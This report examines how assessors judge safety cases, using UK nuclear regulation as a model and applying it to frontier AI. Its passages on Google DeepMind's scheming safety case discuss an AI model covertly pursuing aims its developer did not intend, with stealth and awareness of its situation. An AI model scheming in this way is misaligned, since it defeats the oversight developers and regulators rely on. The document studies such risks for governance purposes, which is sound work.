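# Writing assessment principles and reviewer guidance for frontier AI safety cases

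## Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case and is responsible for it. An assessor, working for a regulator or as an independent reviewer, then decides whether the case is sound. British nuclear regulation formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the practice has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

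Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers, have now written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme in 2024. Much of this work concerns how a developer might build a safety case, but a regulator's assessors need to know how to judge one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, has written guidance for that purpose.

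### Claim, argument and evidence

ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for the regulator's own inspectors published in June 2026, defines the parts of a case in plain terms. A claim is a statement that the case must show to be true, with appropriate confidence. An argument is the reasoning that links the claim to the facts, along with its assumptions and limits. Evidence is the facts on which the reasoning rests.

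ONR gives the sample claim that reactor fuel stays intact, and so contains its radioactive fission products, in normal running and in the faults that designers anticipate. A simplified argument for it could be that the fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes, which hold as long as they stay below a known temperature. The cooling system keeps them below that temperature in normal running and in every anticipated fault, so the fuel stays contained.

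The evidence would include calculated tube temperatures for each fault, laboratory tests that establish the temperature limit, and inspections of fuel already used in a reactor. It would also include a report comparing the computer code's results with experiments. That report bears on the fuel only indirectly, by giving a reason to believe the calculations. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, call such material "backing evidence" and the evidence it supports "direct evidence".

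An assessor can challenge a safety case's evidence or its argument, and the two kinds of problem need different fixes. The evidence may be weak because there were too few tests, or because it relies on a code that nobody has checked at high temperatures. If the argument's list of faults leaves out a blocked cooling channel, more temperature data for the listed faults will not help.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case with the same structure for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of these. The evidence is the model's scores on test tasks used as proxies for those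 abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers disputed the claim that an AI would need stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of some $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The outage shows that ordinary controls can let a hugely damaging change through, but it does not refute Google DeepMind's argument, because it was an accident rather than a scheme. Google DeepMind had supported its claim with little more than the observation that oversight of employees has worked well so far.

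### Regulating by goals

Goal-setting regulation sets the outcome and lets the regulated firm choose the method, which the firm must then justify in a safety case. Penny and colleagues give the example of a path along a cliff. A prescriptive regulator would order the landowner to put a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-setting regulator would require only that the landowner keep people from falling over.

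Penny and colleagues, two of them regulators at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, object to prescriptive rules on several grounds. A firm that has followed the rule has done its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on whoever wrote the rule. Rules are based on past experience and can be a poor fit for new technology. They also reflect best practice at the time of writing, and may later stop a firm from using something better. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) gives an example from nuclear power, where a US presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons".

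Decker, writing for the UK government, also credits rules with letting firms know in advance what they may do, reducing the regulator's discretion, and keeping the regulator answerable for the result. Some of the scholars he reviews think goals will always have to be backed by prescriptive rules where the conduct could cause widespread catastrophe.

Accident statistics do not settle whether safety case regulation works. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, argues for it, but he quotes a 2006 report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive whose investigators found no direct evidence that the onshore regime was lowering the risk of major accidents. They added that such accidents are too rare to provide statistically robust evidence. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, much of it from a former safety case regulator. That is weak support for a whole system of regulation, though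 there are no better statistics on rare events to support prescriptive regulation.

Countries mix the two approaches. A safety case regime can contain fixed rules, for instance on which incidents an operator must report. ONR treats a legal duty as goal-setting only where the law qualifies it with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". This test, also called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. American nuclear regulation is more prescriptive. In Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a consultant who worked on two research projects for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the Commission's approach compliance-based.

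Hopkins describes a dispute that shows what a goal demands of the person applying it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to fine BP $87 million over risks at its Texas City refinery. One issue was a set of relief valves that did not meet a standard of the American Petroleum Institute. BP answered that the standard was only a recommended practice and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. So the two sides argued about whether a rule applied. Hopkins points out that under a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, the question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable. That question is better but much harder, because an inspector cannot answer it by checking a measurement against a table. She has to weigh the danger, the cost of new valves and what comparable plants do, and defend her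 answer to a company that disagrees.

Penny and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they drafted rules for air traffic software. Their draft asked for more rigorous argument and evidence where the safety stakes were higher, on a scale of five levels. They thought a regulator should also ask for more when the requirements were complex, the solution was novel or the organisation had many subcontractors, but they found no acceptable way to write that into the published text. They could, however, set bounds on the arguments and evidence that a regulator would accept for each goal. A regulator that stops prescribing particular safety measures still has to describe, at least roughly, what a good argument for a measure looks like.

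It also has to employ people who are able to reject a safety case. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards that led to the crash. The Air Force had approved the case internally, at a "customer acceptance conference", and no outside regulator had challenged it. Hopkins concludes that a safety case without independent scrutiny may be worthless. The official review of the accident, which ONR summarises for its inspectors, lists faults common to poor safety cases. One is arguing that a platform is safe without examining why it might not be.

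### Writing a case and judging one

A safety case covers one system and is written by that system's developer. A writing standard sets out, for developers in general, which parts a case should include, which notation to draw the argument in, and which methods to use. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, published a manual of this kind in 1998, and researchers at the AI Security Institute have produced templates and sketches for AI safety cases.

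Assessment guidance is for the person who reviews a safety case. It sets out what a sound case should show, how much is enough, and how to reach a decision that the reviewer can explain. ONR describes its Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance of this kind, as a framework for consistent judgements and warns that they do not suffice as design or operational standards. *Regulatory perspective on the review and content of a behaviour-based safety case* (Eaton and Barker, 2018) addresses the narrower question of how a regulator should systematically review the case for a change to a system. This report covers the equivalent guidance for frontier AI.

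A developer can follow a writing standard exactly and still be wrong about the system. An assessor who uses the standard as a checklist will pass that case, and may fail a sound one with an unfamiliar layout. To avoid this, ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular approach or notation and to look at whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to a proposal for turning AI safety arguments into fixed standards. They argue that safety cases developed under goal-setting regulation, which emphasizes flexibility and arguments specific to the context, and that a rigid standard would remove both.

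Guidance written for assessors also influences the people who write safety cases. ONR publishes its principles partly so that dutyholders, its term for the organisations with legal duties for safety, know how inspectors will judge them. A sensible dutyholder therefore consults the principles while writing its safety case. Anyone drafting assessment guidance for AI should expect developers to do the same, and should expect a loosely worded item to result in a heading in every safety case with very little underneath.

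There is little guidance of this sort for frontier AI. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case wrote recommendations for other reviewers, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions only one closely related body of work, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### How a frontier model differs from a reactor

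A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues use the term for models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so the models it covers change as the technology advances.

ONR expects a complete nuclear safety case to cover all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. Covering them all is a long job for a reactor, but the plant has a known purpose and a limited number of operating states. Someone writing a case for an AI model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs for users has no such list to work through. They have to restrict the claim to certain harms or settings, and the assessor has to decide whether the restriction leaves out something that matters.

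Engineers can also calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design before anyone builds it. Nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. Developers train it and then test it to find out what it can do. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers rely too heavily on testing. They argue that aerospace engineers can call a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and that a test without a crash is only one part of the case. In their view, much of the AI literature bases the case for release on the developer having looked for problems and found none. They want the argument to include decisions made during training as well, such as limiting what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons.

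The complaint is fair but incomplete. Such decisions only make a dangerous ability less likely, and the developer still has to test the model to learn whether they worked. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal mathematical methods to struggle with networks of this kind.

AI safety cases can also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. ONR expects a dutyholder to review a nuclear safety case at least every ten years and to manage modifications as they arise in between. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on an assumption that lasts only until the next regular round of tests. The company sets an alert threshold for each critical level of dangerous capability, and if a model does not reach the threshold, it assumes that no model developed before the next round will reach the critical level itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety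 Case* notes that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful as a product, so the developer is working to add an ability that the safety case depends on the model lacking. Reactor operators, by contrast, do not try to weaken the components, such as fuel tubes, that their safety cases rely on.

### What an assessor has to go on

AI developers already publish documents that resemble safety cases. System cards describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and Feakins and colleagues think they contain implicit arguments about risk. Anthropic also issues risk reports, and developers write model reports under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic and systemic risks from its frontier models.

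Google DeepMind's scheming case is unusually explicit by comparison, and its reviewers praised it for that. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the six reviewers, working about a day a week for three months, could not establish some basic facts. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. They did not know whether "model" meant only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis to compare with their own. The case did not define severe harm, so they wrote their own definition, which covered losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single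 incident.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded the missing facts if its staff knew which ones to demand. Filling the gaps with assumptions is risky because the developer can reply that the assessor rejected a case the developer never made. What must a developer tell an assessor about the system, and what must a regulator tell her about how much proof is enough, before she can accept or reject a safety case for reasons she can defend?

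## How the UK nuclear regulator guides its assessors

An ONR inspector works with three levels of text. Acts of Parliament and the conditions of the site licence set what the dutyholder must achieve. The Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) describe what an inspector should expect a safety case to show for any kind of nuclear installation. Each Technical Assessment Guide (TAG) covers one subject in detail, such as fault analysis or safety cases. Only the first level is law, and it contains very little about what a good safety case looks like.

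### The legal duty and the site licence

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer in Great Britain to protect its workers, and anyone else its work might harm, so far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear operators also need a licence from ONR under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and ONR can attach conditions to it in the interests of safety. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence.

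Licence condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which the operation is safe. Conditions 14 and 15 require adequate arrangements for producing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) treats such duties to make arrangements as absolute, so a licensee cannot use cost as a reason for not meeting them.

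ONR decides whether a case is adequate by considering whether it meets the applicable law, including the ALARP duty. The duty's test of gross disproportion comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court said the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove gross disproportion on the balance of probabilities.

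ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* summarises the ALARP test as two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? ONR wants a reasoned argument in reply, which a cost-benefit calculation can support. ONR does not consider whether the dutyholder can afford a measure, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one.

Lawyers disagree about how strongly to favour safety when weighing risk against cost. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment in which the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. ONR still applies the test. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

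Inspectors seldom have to weigh a risk against the burden of reducing it from scratch. The government paper *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* notes that in most cases a dutyholder meets the duty by following established good practice and standards. Relevant good practice is ONR's term for controls that normally reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. A "practice" can be equipment, training, a method of analysis or a risk target. "Good" means good enough to meet the duty. Best practice goes further than the law requires, and ONR tells inspectors not to ask for it in normal circumstances. Whether a practice is "relevant" depends on the plant. For example, a standard for a power reactor's cooling pumps may have little bearing on a waste store.

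ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by other written sources such as international standards, and then unwritten industry practice.

No statute mentions relevant good practice, and a dutyholder may depart from it if it can show that the risk is still ALARP. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR repeated in a new policy that the concept is regulatory rather than legal. Good practice helps least with new technology, where ONR treats whatever practice exists as a starting point and expects a fuller demonstration from the dutyholder. The inspector still has the two questions but much less to compare the answers with.

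### The status of the principles

Inspectors currently use the 2014 edition of the SAPs, last revised in 2020 (ONR, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, 2020). ONR has drafted a replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). Consultation on the draft opened on 27 July 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026) and closed on 18 September. ONR aims to publish the final text in December 2026 (ONR, *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026*, 2026), having earlier planned to do so in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025).

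Both editions open with eight fundamental principles, which ONR based on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For example, they make the organisation that runs the facility responsible for safety and require that no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm. ONR words these principles with "must" because they closely follow legal and international obligations. Nearly all the other principles use "should". ONR explains that what is reasonably practicable depends on the hazard, and that "should" leaves room for alternatives that are as safe or safer. An installation that meets all the detailed principles relevant to it should also satisfy an inspector on the fundamental ones.

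Most of the detailed principles do not apply everywhere. ONR calls them a reference set and makes inspectors responsible for choosing which to use, since a principle for power reactors may not apply to a fuel factory. It also tells inspectors to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle. Choosing the principles is therefore part of the judgement, and an inspector who leaves out a relevant one can approve a case without noticing that the reasoning is incomplete.

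A dutyholder can also depart from the approach in the SAPs. For example, the designer of a reactor cooled by natural circulation might want to leave out backup pumps that an inspector would normally expect. The inspector has to consider the case on its merits, and the designer has to demonstrate that the plant achieves an equivalent safety outcome. The 2014 edition tells inspectors to advise such a designer to discuss the method beforehand, and warns that ONR may examine the demonstration in greater depth. The draft keeps the equivalence test but drops the warning, and says only that inspectors "could" point out that early discussion saves effort.

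ONR has cut the document from 225 pages to about 120. According to the consultation document (ONR, 2026), it merged overlapping principles, moved detail elsewhere and removed expectations specific to particular hazards or graphite reactor cores. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help with the drafting. The engineering chapter is still the longest, and other chapters cover subjects such as fault analysis, radiation protection and decommissioning.

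Some of the wording changes affect what an inspector can ask for. Under the older fundamental principle on safety assessment, dutyholders must take "a comprehensive and systematic approach". The draft replaces this with a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, the phrase British law already uses for workplace risk assessments. ONR's ALARP guide counts the SAPs themselves as relevant good practice, but the draft describes most of them as a source of potential good practice, if they are relevant to the circumstances. Under the new wording, an inspector who cites a principle has to explain why it fits the plant in question.

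ONR has also dropped a passage on precaution from the introduction. Under the 2014 edition, inspectors should err on the side of safety when the size of a radiological hazard is uncertain. If nobody can show that a hazard is absent, the dutyholder should assume one of an appropriate size and justify the choice. The new introduction keeps a milder provision, under which inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. The older passage would suit AI principles better, because a developer will often be unable to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

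### Eight principles for safety cases

The draft has a chapter on safety cases with eight principles, numbered SC.1 to SC.8. They apply whatever the plant or the technical subject.

| Principle | What ONR expects |
|---|---|
| SC.1 Purpose | The case considers the risks and justifies adequate controls over the life of the installation, in normal running and in faults or accidents. |
| SC.2 Ownership | Those in the dutyholder's organisation with direct responsibility for safety own the case. |
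| SC.3 Production process | The dutyholder's process for producing cases matches the nuclear safety risk. |
| SC.4 Lifecycle | At each stage a valid case demonstrates control of the hazard and takes account of earlier and later stages. |
| SC.5 Characteristics | The case is accurate, usable, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced, forward-thinking and implementable. |
| SC.6 Content and implementation | The case identifies what operators and managers need to do to maintain safety, and how the dutyholder will put this into effect. |
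| SC.7 Uncertainty | The case identifies areas of uncertainty and applies enough conservatism to give the required confidence in its claims. |
| SC.8 Maintenance | The dutyholder keeps the case up to date and reviews it periodically. |

Under SC.1, the main user of a safety case is the dutyholder. Its directors need accurate information on the controls they are accountable for, and its operators need to know what the case requires of them. The dutyholder should still write the case so that an independent reviewer can examine it. SC.3 covers that review and a new subject, the use of AI in safety cases. If AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis of a case, the dutyholder should make this clear to the reader and check that the output suits its purpose.

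Under SC.4, what makes a safety case adequate depends on the stage of the project. An early design case consists mostly of intentions, claims and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs developed arguments and evidence. ONR expects an adequate case before a project moves to its next stage. For example, before construction begins, it wants confidence that the building's layout does not rule out safe operation, because a flawed layout is hard to correct afterwards.

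SC.6 connects the safety argument to how the plant is run. The case should set out the operating limits, procedures, training and supervision, the maintenance and testing it relies on, and the requirements for emergency planning. ONR warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe. If a case assumes monthly valve tests but the maintenance team does not know about them, the argument may still be valid, but it no longer describes how the plant is run.

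SC.7 is about conservatism, which means choosing pessimistic values so that errors fall on the safe side. Where the dutyholder is unsure how strong a material is or how well a method of analysis works, it should add an appropriate margin. These margins can add up, however. Suppose an analyst doubles the estimated heat output, halves the coolant flow and doubles the time that operators take to react. Each choice may be prudent, but together they describe a fault that could hardly happen. ONR therefore suggests looking at the conservatism of the whole analysis as well as that of its separate parts.

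ONR treats excessive conservatism without justification as a fault in a safety case, just as it does too little conservatism. Another fault is using a margin meant for one uncertainty to cover something else. For example, if an engineer has added thickness because the strength of a weld is uncertain, the dutyholder cannot use that thickness to excuse a missing inspection.

### Numbers for risk

ONR also gives inspectors numbers to compare a plant's risk with. They come from the Tolerability of Risk framework, which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, extended in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The framework divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It is broadly acceptable for both below 1 in 1,000,000.

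In the draft, ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level and the lower one the regulatory focus level. For the risk that any one person, on or off the site, dies from radiation in an accident, the basic safety level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the regulatory focus level is 1 in 1,000,000. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, either immediately or later from radiation exposure, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

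Smaller accidents have their own scale, based on radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). At the basic safety level, accidents at a facility that give someone off the site between 0.1 and 1 mSv may occur once a year in total. Each tenfold increase in dose cuts the permitted frequency tenfold, down to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 mSv. The regulatory focus level sets frequencies a hundred times lower for every dose range.

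ONR pays significant attention to any installation that operates, or is planned to operate, above a basic safety level. Older plants can exceed that level because they were designed to earlier standards or have deteriorated. The inspector then concentrates on whether further improvements are reasonably practicable. She should accept continued operation only if the dutyholder shows that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term, and should ask for a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise she must consider whether ONR should shut the facility down or restrict what it does.

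Between the two levels the risk is tolerable, but the dutyholder must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and the inspector judges whether the dutyholder has done so. Below the regulatory focus level, she should stop seeking improvements and check only that the risk estimate is credible and the arguments behind it hold. The legal duty still applies below that level. In the 2014 edition, ONR notes that the duty extends below the broadly acceptable boundary and that, however high the standards are, "improvements should always be sought".

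The regulatory focus level replaces what the 2014 edition called a basic safety objective. ONR changed the name to make clear that the figure guides ONR's own attention and is not a target for dutyholders. It also raised some of the figures, including the yearly dose in normal operation for a person living near a site, from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, and for an employee who does not work with radiation, from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. ONR justifies the first change partly by how accurately such doses can be measured in practice, and the second by a code of practice that expects doses above 1 mSv a year to be unlikely. A yearly dose of 0.05 mSv to a neighbour exceeds the old objective but not the new level, so inspectors would no longer press the plant's operator to reduce it.

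ONR limits how far inspectors can rely on these numbers. The framework has no legal status and does not by itself justify recommending a particular action. Inspectors should not always demand a detailed calculation. Where a complex plant needs one, the usual method is probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often accidents would occur by combining the chances that equipment and people fail. When comparing risk with the boundaries, the dutyholder should use best estimates where it can, because the original boundaries came from real industrial data. A case may therefore need pessimistic figures to show that a safety system has enough margin and realistic ones to show where the plant stands on the risk scale.

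ONR tells inspectors that apparent compliance with a risk figure does not establish that a situation is acceptably safe. It also tells them to look very carefully at any cost-benefit argument for departing from well-established good practice.

A dutyholder can make a yearly risk figure look better by keeping a dangerous activity short. A separate principle in the draft, RF.2, covers such periods of heightened risk, for example when workers break into a sealed structure during decommissioning. The safety case cannot argue only that the period is short, and it should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer time. The dutyholder must show that it has controls in place and has considered how to reverse the situation if something goes wrong. ONR warns inspectors about dutyholders that keep extending the period because they have not finished the work.

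The numbers may change before the final edition or soon after it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk the country tolerates. In a statement to Parliament of the same title, the energy minister (Shanks, 2026) accepts the review's assessment that the present system is "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". The government planned an expert panel on the framework, which was due to report by June 2026 according to Reed Smith, and ONR intends to update its figures once it has the findings. Wangmo reports that by the end of September the government was more than 90 days late with clarifications on risk definitions. The review's argument is a good one, because what chance of a hundred deaths a country should accept is a political question on which engineers have no special authority. Inspectors still have to judge safety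 cases while they wait for the government to decide.

### From one line to a page of guidance

ONR's definitions of claim, argument and evidence come from TAG-001, its guide on safety cases, which is part of the lowest level of guidance. ONR issued it partly to restore the safety case as "a practical tool" for dutyholders, in the words of an official quoted in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The guide still uses the numbering of the 2014 principles, so ownership of the safety case is SC.8 in the guide and SC.2 in the draft. Both list the same nine qualities, and for each one the guide adds typical expectations and symptoms of problems, the latter drawn from past experience.

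| Quality | What it means | One symptom of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case represents the plant, people and processes as they are. | It does not reflect the actual state of the facility. |
| Usable | All its users can find and understand it. | The main document has too much detail. |
| Complete | It considers all activities, modes of operation, faults, hazards, safety functions and measures, and legal requirements. | The authors add ALARP arguments after the decisions. |
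| Evidential | Verifiable evidence supports its arguments and claims. | It relies on expert judgement without enough rigour and challenge. |
| Robust | It uses a graded approach and sound principles, such as several independent barriers. | It relies too heavily on probabilities or administrative controls. |
| Integrated | It includes dependencies on other facilities and services, and links to cases for other purposes, such as security. | The parts are there, but nothing shows how they fit together. |
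| Balanced | It recognises strengths, weaknesses, optimism, conservatism and uncertainty. | It reflects a "good news culture". |
| Forward-thinking | It considers safe operation for the facility's lifetime, and decommissioning. | The case for an ageing plant describes the plant as built. |
| Implementable | It identifies what people need to do to deliver the claims in practice. | Requirements lie scattered through the text. |

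The symptoms are useful because a developer can claim any of these qualities in good faith. Few developers would call their own case unbalanced, but an inspector can check whether the developer has put off an easily fixed problem to an action plan with no firm date. ONR also reproduces seven traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a defect so that the developer can avoid redesigning the system. Another is that elaborate diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident in an argument.

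The draft SAPs explain "evidential" in a single line: verifiable evidence should support sound and clearly articulated arguments, which support the safety claims. An inspector could not tell from this where to look. In TAG-001, ONR expands it into five expectations, and the earlier example of reactor fuel in sealed metal tubes shows what each would mean in practice.

The evidence should be relevant, accessible and verifiable. If the argument depends on the temperature at which the tubes fail, the inspector should be able to open the laboratory reports and check that the tests used the same alloy as the reactor.

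The case should also identify its key assumptions, the basis for them, and how sensitive the result is to each. For example, an analyst who has assumed a certain coolant flow might recalculate the tube temperature at a lower flow. If a small drop in flow takes the tubes past their temperature limit, much of the case depends on the assumed flow, and the inspector will want good evidence for it.

ONR asks for evidence behind any assumptions about random and systematic uncertainties. Repeated tests on identical tubes give slightly different failure temperatures, which is a random uncertainty. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees low causes a systematic one. More tests reduce the random uncertainty but not the thermometer's error, so evidence about systematic uncertainty is still needed even after many tests.

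Claims about how well people and equipment perform need support too. The case might include a claim that an operator will open a valve within 20 minutes of an alarm. Timed exercises in a simulator would be evidence for that, but a written procedure for opening the valve would not. ONR lists poorly supported claims about timely operator action among its symptoms.

Finally, the dutyholder should show that its methods of analysis are fit for purpose. For the tube temperatures, the evidence is the report that compares the computer code with experiments. If the experiments covered only normal running, they give little reason to trust the code's results for a severe fault.

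ONR allows expert judgement as evidence but objects when a dutyholder uses it to support a claim without sufficient rigour and challenge. Under "balanced", it also warns about experts who concentrate on giving a positive answer. An inspector can ask who the experts were, what information they had and whether anyone argued the other side, but she still has to decide how much challenge was sufficient.

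TAG-001 does not specify how much evidence is enough either. ONR says only that the quality of the evidence should match the size of the potential risks and the complexity of the case. To find out how many laboratory tests a temperature limit needs, an inspector has to consult the guides on that technical subject, engineering standards, or industry practice on earlier reactors.

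## Checking what an AI regulator needs before it can write such guidance

ONR's inspectors have a decision to make about a particular plant and legal power to back that decision. They also have a test of acceptable risk, good practice to compare the safety case with, and specialist colleagues who can demand to see the site and its records. An assessor of frontier AI has only some of these things, and how many depends on who employs her.

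### A decision to take and the power to enforce it

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, comes closest to ONR's position. Under the Act, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's code of practice offers providers a recognised way to comply, though they may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

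Companies that sign the code adopt a framework to ensure that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable", in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, which contains most of a safety case although it isn't called one. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires companies to justify in detail in this report why the model's risks are acceptable, and to identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

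However, the AI Office does not license models. A reactor operator has to wait for ONR's permission at certain stages, whereas an AI developer can send in its report and release the model. An assessor who finds the report unconvincing can ask for more information, and the Commission may eventually restrict a product that people already use. The assessor's guidance would have to explain how weak an argument must be to justify such a restriction.

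In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. With so few, assessors could get to know each developer well, but they would build precedents slowly. The drafters also want the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. That guidance would be a natural place to publish what its assessors look for.

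OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That law requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and the state can seek penalties from a company that does not follow its own framework. But a company does not need an official to accept its safety argument before it releases a model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no statutory power over developers, so a company can release a model even if the institute tells it that its argument is weak.

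Outside reviewers working under voluntary commitments also can only comment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised compliance reviews, but judging a safety case is much closer to an adequacy review. Under the "minimalist" option the paper offers companies, even a finding of noncompliance would not delay any action.

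The people who can refuse a model before release therefore mostly work for its developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils at Google DeepMind approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These committees could already use assessment guidance. They have more power over a release than any outside assessor but much less independence, and a lack of independence was also the Royal Air Force's problem with the Nimrod.

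Several proposals would move some of this power outside the companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that submission would be voluntary at first, though he thought it could later become mandatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. That would create the kind of decision an assessor needs, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports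 that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

### No legal test of acceptable risk

British law on self-driving vehicles shows what is missing for frontier AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 the government began consulting on ten draft principles for applying that standard, set out in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). Ministers will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to assess each year how authorised vehicles perform.

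A test in statute also makes the guidance easier to criticise, because critics can compare the draft with it. Under one draft principle, vehicles should be "considerate around" the road users most at risk. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that this seems weaker than the standard Parliament had set, that of a careful and competent driver.

Nobody has set such a standard for frontier AI, and the driving standard, which is based on careful and competent human drivers, would be hard to copy. Millions of people drive, so there are records of how often they crash. No comparable group of people does a frontier model's work, serving millions of users at once with a small chance of helping one of them make a biological weapon.

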